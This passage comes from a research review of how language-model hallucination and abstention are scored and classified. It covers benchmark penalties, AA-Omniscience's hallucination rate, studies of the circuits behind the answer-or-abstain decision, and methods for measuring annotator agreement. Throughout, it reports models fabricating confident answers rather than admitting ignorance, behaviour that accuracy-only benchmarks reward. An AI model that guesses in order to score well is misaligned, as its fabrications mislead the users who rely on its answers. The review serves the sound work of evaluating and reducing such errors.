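| 9 | 90% | −300 | −35 |

Model A could be model B with its 35 abstentions replaced by guesses, 5 of them right. Those guesses raise accuracy by 5 percentage points, but they lower the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is above one-sixth. At L = 9, even model B would score higher by abstaining on every question, because only 85% of its answers are right. GeneTuring's score of −1 for a hallucination corresponds to L = 1.

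Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench, which uses real conversations with chatbots, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score a fabricated answer above an admission of ignorance, because its instructions suggest 3 or 4 out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

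Reporting calibration alongside accuracy isn't enough either. A model that always gave wrong answers and attached 0% confidence to each would be perfectly calibrated.

Accuracy can rank one model above another because it guesses more often, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. When told that only right answers counted and that it should guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instructions.

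These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right. It originally got 43% of its attempted questions right. If those answers stayed about the same, only around 9% of its extra guesses were right, so most of its abstentions were warranted. The genomics results didn't include this comparison between attempted and abstained questions.

### Four models and a consistency check

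Kalai and colleagues then asked whether different scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a consistency check that reduces fabrication. A model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". In February 2026, the team ran SimpleQA on four leading models.

They ran the test with and without telling the models the scoring rule. The stated rules gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* points for abstaining. This creates the same incentives as an error penalty. At L = 3, for instance, abstaining earns 0.75, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The table gives average scores per 100 questions, converted to penalty-based scoring.

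| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Same, with check | Score at L = 1, rule not stated | Same, with check | Score at L = 1, rule stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check raised every model's score at L = 1 but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Judging by the scores, it removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions for GPT-5.

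Kalai and colleagues conclude that stating the scoring rule removes the conflict, because the check then helps at every penalty, including zero. But abstaining has no benefit at zero, so there they used a different procedure, having the model pick the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points, and it might well have raised ordinary accuracy too. At a penalty of L = 1, the check already helped when the models didn't know the rule, so the penalty itself provides much of the incentive.

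Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour. Without the check, Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 2 to 22, and in all but one case the models abstained more as the threshold went up. But they still didn't abstain enough at L = 3 and L = 9, where all four had negative scores without the check and would have done better to abstain on every question. At L = 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although it was supposed to answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

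### Penalties outside a test

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt mentions a penalty and to guess otherwise. The experiment doesn't rule this out, since it involved no training and every question came from the same test. Kim and Jung's results also suggest caution, since a warning in the instructions made a big difference in their study too.

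The experiment shows which method a developer would choose under each scoring rule. That is good evidence about incentives, but it does not show that accuracy scores caused the fabrication. A developer can also reduce fabrication because customers complain about it, whatever the benchmarks reward.

The right penalty also depends on how the answer will be used. A made-up acronym is usually harmless, while a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could kill someone. Stating the penalty removes the need to agree on a single value, but someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong melting point.

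Answers with several parts are harder to score. Kalai and colleagues consider only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and leave hedges such as "I would guess" for later work. One could apply the penalty to each claim separately. Suppose an expert expects ten points, as in the question about quantum critical points in superconductors, and the penalty L is 3. An answer with only two points, both correct, would score 2, while an answer with six correct points and two fabrications would score 0. The rule would then reward a model for leaving out anything doubtful without saying so. Models would fabricate less but give more partial answers, which readers are bad at noticing. Giving extra credit for saying what is missing would help.

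### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has run a test with a penalty since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents it as a measure of both factual recall and the ability to abstain. The original version has 6,000 questions in six domains, one of which covers science, engineering and mathematics, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

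The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses L = 1. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Model A from the example above would have a rate of 100%, because it gave wrong answers to all 40 questions it did not get right. Model B's rate would be 22% (10 out of 45), although only 15% of the answers it gave were wrong. Partial answers count only in the denominator, so replacing a fabrication with a partial answer lowers the rate as much as abstaining would.

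In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on version 1.1, with 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, share of all questions | about 59% | 68% |
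| Wrong, share of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score (L = 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Score at L = 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ in much the same way as models A and B. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can check every answer; otherwise, Gemini 4 Carbon is better.

In September, on the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. It therefore got about 24% of all questions wrong, or a quarter of those it attempted. Its answers to another 2.4% of all questions were neither right nor wrong, so they were presumably partial. Compared with Fable 5, it gave about as many additional wrong answers as additional right ones, and its net score didn't change.

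Some of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5 came from an older model, which receives requests that trigger Anthropic's safety filters. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this in about 8% of tasks when it tested Fable 5 in June, mostly on scientific questions in AA-Omniscience and similar tests.

Models have improved rapidly since the benchmark's launch, when the best scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, but its hallucination rate was 88%. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%. The questions have changed since then, so the comparison is inexact, but that change is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Models can evidently learn to abstain much more often without losing most of their right answers.

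A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, if it declines to answer often enough. In September, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined almost every question it couldn't answer and perhaps many that it could.

Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. On this formula model B gets 9.4 points and model A only 6. At least one prominent ranking therefore no longer rewards the kind of guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. But the formula can lower a model's score when it gets more answers right. If a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions learns the answer to a question it had declined, it gains 0.10 points for accuracy but loses 0.11 for its hallucination rate, because its 22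 errors are now a share of 31 questions it did not answer correctly, instead of 32. The net score does not penalize a model for this improvement.

### Inside the decision to answer

Scores can show that a model guesses too much, but not what happens inside it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models with 3–14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 items from each of three tests: questions with no definitive answer, questions about passages that may not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

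Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score for a word that would begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive result predicts that the model will answer. This prediction was correct in 97.6% of cases.

The difference was larger for a randomly chosen answerable item than for a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. Still, the difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable items, ranging from 11% in Qwen 9B to 41% in Gemma 4B. In these cases, the models were about to answer even though they contained information that the question had no answer.

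The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network to find where this happens. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable items, while pressing all of them first towards open and then towards closed. A median of 5.2% of components resisted this pressure, and these were the ones that mattered. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted mostly in the last fifth of the network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to abstain often comes too late and is too weak to overturn the push to answer.

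One result fits this account poorly. When the researchers removed the components that favoured answering, the models answered more often. 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The researchers suggest that these components also help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, which did become much harder without them. That is plausible, but it would mean the components do more than push the model towards answering.

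Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of the unanswerable items, but it raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of the answerable ones. The model only became more cautious, as in the Arctic test. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small separate network to read the individual components and decide whether the model should answer. The network raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7%. It also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two tests it hadn't been trained on.

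The study covers only unanswerable questions, and *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* suggests its results may not carry over to answerable questions that a model gets wrong.

### When a familiar association wins

Models also give wrong answers when they have all the facts they need. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question is a short biography that fits both, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately, with web search off, to distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that fails to use it.

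In one example, a model must choose which physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but text about special relativity mentions Einstein so often that a model may choose him anyway. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. In many cases, the model that made the error had correctly answered separate questions about the same facts.

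A second set of 500 questions covers everyday choices like whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, even though walking is the usual advice for such a short distance. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The models could not abstain in either set, so the results measure wrong choices, not failures to admit ignorance.

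Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theorem. Under its assumptions, if a misleading association is sufficiently more common in the training text than the correct one, the model is more likely to give the misleading answer. One assumption is that, once the question has named the two candidates, the rest of the text does not change their relative plausibility under the model. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the decisive fact is in the rest of the text. Hu and colleagues present it as a special case, for candidates that rarely appeared together in the model's training text. That case can't describe most of the scientist questions, since even the worst configuration got almost 63% of them right.

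The experiments are more convincing than the theorem, and they point to a kind of error that the argument about one-off facts does not cover. Memorizing more facts would not help a model that has already learned who formulated special relativity. A penalty for errors might not help much either if the familiar association also raises the model's confidence.

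## How error classifications are built and how far they agree

Published error rates can't show whether models fabricate more in materials science than in genomics, because researchers sorted the answers differently. The table shows where a disclaimer, a partial answer and a fabrication would fall in five classifications: the patterns that Cheung and colleagues found in MSQA, GeneTuring's scores, the taxonomy that Martin-Boyle and colleagues built with NASA scientists, the scale that Acharya and colleagues used for NuclearQA, and the error types in MatSciBench.

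| Classification | Disclaimer | Partial answer | Fabrication | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSQA | A pattern of its own | A pattern of its own | A pattern of its own | Whether a disclaimer was warranted |
| GeneTuring | "Incapacity awareness", worth 0 | A score between 0 and 1, on questions with several correct items | "Hallucination", worth −1, if nothing in the answer is right | A fabrication inside a partly correct answer; whether a disclaimer was warranted |
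| NASA taxonomy | No category, though a false claim that information is missing can count as a system failure | "Incomplete answer" | "Incorrect answer", which includes seven forms of hallucination | A warranted disclaimer |
| NuclearQA | No label; a grader could give 3, 2 or 1 | 4 | 3 if it is on topic, otherwise 2 or 1 | An admission of ignorance; a partly correct answer with something made up |
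| MatSciBench | No category; probably "other" or "domain knowledge" | "Solution strategy" or "problem comprehension" | "Hallucinated content" if it looks invented, "domain knowledge" if it looks misremembered | Any error after the one that gets the label |

Only MSQA and GeneTuring have a clear place for all three, and neither separates warranted disclaimers from unwarranted ones.

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, made that distinction for a much simpler task, answering questions about a Samsung television manual. They labelled an "I don't know" reply good if the relevant section of the manual lacked the answer and bad if the section contained it. Among 700 replies from seven models, they counted 172 good and 3 bad "I don't know" replies, 71 hallucinations and 23 partial answers.

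The manual made this easy to judge, but no similar document shows what a model could have answered from memory about, for example, the flexibility of a plant protein.

### Which answers to read

Researchers often read only the wrong answers, so they miss faulty reasoning behind correct ones. *OmniMatBench* (2026) describes a question about choosing a material for an elastic hinge from a chart of strength and stiffness. The question gave both values, so the model only had to find the matching region of the chart. Instead, it derived an unnecessary formula for optimizing hinges but still chose the right material. Experts had noted in advance that this was not an optimization problem, so graders could mark the reasoning down.

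The share of each error type also depends on the mix of questions. In MatSciBench, gaps in domain knowledge were among the most common errors on text-only questions but made up only 16.9% of 781 errors on questions with images, where misreading figures was the most common error. The 781 exclude ambiguous replies and replies the software could not parse, some of which may have been disclaimers.

Pooling answers from several models can also hide differences. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, often with software tools. On one set of hard questions, 36.8% of failed attempts with a program called OpenCode contained repetitive cycles, compared with 39.4% with another, ZeroClaw. OpenCode had the lower rate with each of the three models tested, but the pooled rates are close because a larger share of its failures came from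 models that repeated themselves a lot.

Some samples can't be used to estimate how common errors are. For *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) read a targeted selection of answers to astronomy olympiad questions and found incomplete derivations, numerical or unit errors, misused figures, and answers that ignored an earlier part of the problem. They declined to estimate how common these were because they had labelled only part of the answers. They were right to decline, because a hand-picked sample is likely to over-represent striking failures.

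### Who reads them, and with which categories

The three annotators in the television study were doctoral students in linguistics, who could do the job because they had the manual. Most questions in this field need a specialist annotator, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an overview of human evaluations of machine-written text in which only 28% of the studies used subject experts.

For *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) collected questions that peer reviewers had raised about research papers and asked the papers' authors to answer them. Of 579 questions, the authors marked 112 as unanswerable from the published paper, so a disclaimer is the right reply to those. The authors' written answers varied a lot in detail, so a reply that omits an important point could pass if the author's answer omits it too. The researchers added versions reworded by GPT-4, but these can't supply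 points the author left out.

People classifying errors can develop categories from the answers or start with a fixed list. A fixed list makes studies easier to compare but has no category for unexpected errors, such as the imaginary Twitter conversations that Llama 2 wrote in response to NuclearQA questions.

The NASA taxonomy came from experts' comments, but before coding, the experts received two broad ideas to guide them, "errors of inclusion" and "errors of omission". The taxonomy's division between incorrect and incomplete answers may therefore partly reflect those instructions. Lewis and colleagues drew up their categories from one set of replies and had the annotators apply them to another, which tests whether the categories work on replies they were not based on.

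### One label or several

Giving each answer a single label makes the percentages add up to 100 but hides any second fault. Lewis and colleagues used the label that most of the three annotators chose. If all three disagreed, the answer got the most serious of their labels. Hallucination ranked as the most serious, and a bad "I don't know" ranked as less serious than a partial answer.

The three annotators each chose a different label for only 3 of the 700 replies, so this ranking hardly mattered. The majority rule decided another 255. Under that rule, a reply that two annotators called good and one called a hallucination would count as good. This filters out careless labels, but it also discards a fabrication that only one annotator noticed.

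Martin-Boyle and colleagues applied every label that fitted. This suits long expert answers better but leaves open what to count. AlphaDiana has an extreme example from a related analysis, in which a model labelled each step of the agents' work. In one group of 75 failed attempts, 61.0% of all steps involved using a tool, but all of these tool-use steps came from a single very long attempt. Averaging the share across attempts gave 1.3%. Similarly, one long answer with twenty invented citations could dominate a count of fabrications. Counting the answers that contain at least one fabrication avoids this.

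Errors can also be weighted differently. In *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad on Astronomy & Astrophysics*, Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted errors into eight types and counted the exam points lost to each. Conceptual and geometric mistakes together accounted for 60–70% of the points lost on theory exams. If a mistake led to wrong numbers in later steps, the graders deducted points only for the original mistake. This is fairer than labelling only the first error, because graders still deduct points for a separate mistake later.

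However, the examiners set the weights. Models lose few points to calculation errors on the theory papers and many more on the data analysis papers, partly because the official marking scheme gives many points for calculation there. A few answers can also have a large effect. GPT-5 lost 18 points on one easy question, almost a tenth of all the points available for easy theory questions.

### What is wrong, and why

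Some categories describe a symptom, meaning what is wrong with the answer, and others describe its cause. For example, a missing calibration frequency is a symptom, and its cause might be that the retrieval software didn't find the relevant sentence or that the model didn't use it.

MSQA's error patterns mostly describe symptoms, MatSciBench's mostly describe causes, and the NASA taxonomy includes both. The same answer can therefore be both "incomplete" and a "retrieval failure", so adding the two counts would count it twice.

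A reader with a good reference answer can usually tell what is wrong with a model's answer, but needs more evidence to find the cause. For PeerQA, scientists highlighted the sentences in their own papers that answered each question, so a researcher can check whether the search software found them. With the best of eight search methods, the first ten results included on average about 69% of the relevant paragraphs. A model that saw only those ten would sometimes give a partial answer because the search had missed something relevant. The check is imperfect because the program that extracted the text occasionally lost a highlighted paragraph.

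The wording of an answer may also not reveal false certainty. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Both also rated how well each result could be predicted without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% whatever rating they gave.

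The models were from about a year ago and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Overall they did about as well as the experts, so a table of right and wrong answers would not have shown the difference. A rating of "not predictable" is close to a disclaimer, and from these models it gave the user almost no information.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label answers independently will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

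kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeler uses each label. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a model's labels with a person's for 521 details of academic references, such as dates and journal names. The person used the three labels for 21.5%, 59.9% and 18.6% of the details, and the model used them for 30.3%, 50.9% and 18.8%. Multiplying the two shares for each label and adding the results gives a chance agreement of about 40%. The person and the model agreed on 80.4% of the details, so kappa was 0.67.

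Simple agreement can greatly overstate how well readers agree when a label is rare. Suppose two readers each find disclaimers in 5 of 100 answers, but have only 2 of those answers in common. They agree on 94 answers, but in 92 of those neither reader found a disclaimer, and kappa is only 0.37.

Researchers have no settled standard for a good kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch describe their 0.67 as just below the usual threshold of 0.70 for substantial agreement. Lewis and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for more than two readers, and call 0.625 substantial.

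It is useful to identify where disagreements occur. Rao and Callison-Burch's kappa rose to 0.77 when they left out publication type, and to 0.84 when they also left out DOIs. One recurring problem was how to label a preprint's DOI when the reference gave the published version's DOI. A clearer rule could settle such cases.

Fine distinctions are also hard to apply. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Two people judged whether a model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.54. Merging "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raised it to 0.67. Agreement was 0.91 on whether the reply contained an explicit apology, which is easy to see in the text.

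*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports even higher agreement. Two raters sorted 30 grading mistakes into seven categories and agreed on 29, for a kappa of 0.957. The paper attributes this to definitions based on concrete, observable behaviour. An example of such a definition would be "gives a number that differs from the reference answer" rather than "shows poor understanding".

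### How many answers are enough

If a reader finds 10 fabrications in a random sample of 50 answers, the estimated rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%. With 40 fabrications in 200 answers, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from about 15% to 26%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many answers. If a reader finds no disclaimers in 50 answers, the true rate could still be about 7%.

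These intervals cover only the luck of the sample. They don't include mistakes by the readers or bias in how someone chose the questions.

In the television study, the best of the retrained models hallucinated in 6 of its 100 replies, compared with 13 for the original. The intervals are roughly 3–12% and 8–21%, so the improvement could be due to chance. The significant improvement that the researchers claim is in the total number of good replies, which rose from 75 to 91.

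The five main studies differ in what they report. Acharya and colleagues give full counts for NuclearQA, but only one expert scored each reply, so agreement cannot be measured. GeneTuring and MatSciBench report rates for each category. Martin-Boyle and colleagues count the experts who raised a fault but give no measure of agreement. Cheung and colleagues give no counts for their three patterns, and their agreement figure covers whether answers were correct, not which pattern they fitted.

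### When the reference answer is wrong

Some apparent model errors are mistakes in the answer key. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 437 of the 580 college-level science problems in SciBench, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed its failures in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*. At least two graduate students examined each failure and sorted it by cause. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 before they discussed their differences.

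They found three faulty items. In one, event A has a probability of 0.8, event B has a probability of 0.5, and the probability of at least one of them is 0.9. The probability of both is therefore 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4, the answer GPT-5.2 gave. The key has 0.9, which is impossible because A and B can't happen together more often than B happens. Other problems lacked information. One required including air resistance "in the previous problem" but omitted that problem's numbers, so a disclaimer would have been a good reply.

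The review seems to contain a similar mistake. In one example, a ball is thrown upward at 20 metres per second, and the model has to find when it returns to the ground. The answer key gives 0.68 seconds, and the model answered 4.04. The reviewers classified this as an error of scale and suggested that the model had used the Moon's gravity. But the ball would take 2 × 20 / 9.8, or about 4.1 seconds, on Earth and about 25 seconds on the Moon. The model's answer is therefore close to correct for the problem as printed, although the original may have included other details. The two answers also differ only sixfold, while the reviewers define a scale error as a hundredfold difference or more.

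Kappa can't detect this kind of mistake, because readers who trust the same wrong key may well agree on the same wrong diagnosis.

As models improve, wrong reference answers account for a larger share of their apparent errors. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong and a model really misses 25% of the questions, about one in 26 of its apparent errors comes from a wrong reference answer. If it really misses 2%, about one in three does.

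### Models that assign the labels

Reading hundreds of answers is slow, so researchers often have a model assign the error categories. Models are better at judging whether an answer is correct than at identifying what is wrong with it. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test based on riddles from many cultures, model graders agreed with people about correctness at a kappa of 0.79–0.81, and people agreed with each other at 0.80. For finer types of response, agreement between models and people was 0.38–0.52, and the human annotators also agreed less with each other about error types. Two model graders shared about two-thirds of their mistakes, so agreement between models is weak evidence that either is right.

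In the study of user disagreement, the model grader's kappa with a person on the four-way label was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* concludes that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself. That conclusion is only partly convincing, because the model clearly had trouble with some replies that people found easy. When both people chose the same one of the four labels, the model matched them only 44.9% of the time. With the labels merged into two, it matched them 85.2% of the time.

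Across 17 error codes, the model that labelled failed attempts in AlphaDiana agreed with two human annotators 88.0% of the time on average, slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other (86.8%). These figures make it look more reliable, but the check covered only 42 attempts, and most of the codes probably didn't apply to most of them. Agreement that a code didn't apply would make both percentages high, as in the example of the rare disclaimers.

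Partial credit depends heavily on the grader. Lama and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same astronomy answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The two graders gave identical scores to 61% to 88% of answers, depending on which of five models had written them. GPT-5 rated AstroSage 70B, a model trained on astronomy, about the same (0.333) as the general-purpose GPT-OSS 20B (0.328). Claude rated GPT-OSS 20B (0.488) well above AstroSage 70B (0.363). The choice of grader could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about the value of specialist training.

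Some automatic scores can't handle disclaimers. Lewis and colleagues used FactScore, which splits a reply into separate claims and checks each one against a reference text. They found it unsuitable for "I don't know" replies and did not use it on the test set in which many questions were unanswerable.

### A minimal procedure

A reviewer with a few hundred answers and one colleague could do the following.

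1. Draw the answers at random from everything the model wrote, including answers already marked correct. About 200 per model gives a usable estimate for common faults.
2. Have someone who knows the field check the reference answers before seeing the model's replies, and remove questions with a wrong key or missing information. Keep any that are unanswerable on purpose.
3. Read about 30 other answers and describe their faults in free words. Turn these notes into short definitions of things a reader can see in the text, each with an example and a rule for borderline cases.
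4. For each sampled answer, record separately whether it contains a disclaimer, omits something essential or states something false. "Water boils at 85 °C, but I'm not sure at what pressure" gets a yes for all three.
5. Put each question that drew a disclaimer to the model again, with time to reason and an instruction to give its best answer. Several correct attempts suggest that the disclaimer was unwarranted. One correct attempt may be a lucky guess.
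6. Name a cause only if there is evidence for it, such as the passages that the retrieval software returned.
7. Have both readers label at least 100 of the answers independently. Calculate agreement and kappa for each label before discussing any differences.
8. Report the number of answers with each fault, the size of the sample and the confidence interval, separately for each model.
9. If a model is to label further answers, first compare it with the two readers on each label. Then check some of the answers in which it found no fault, since omissions are what model graders miss most often.
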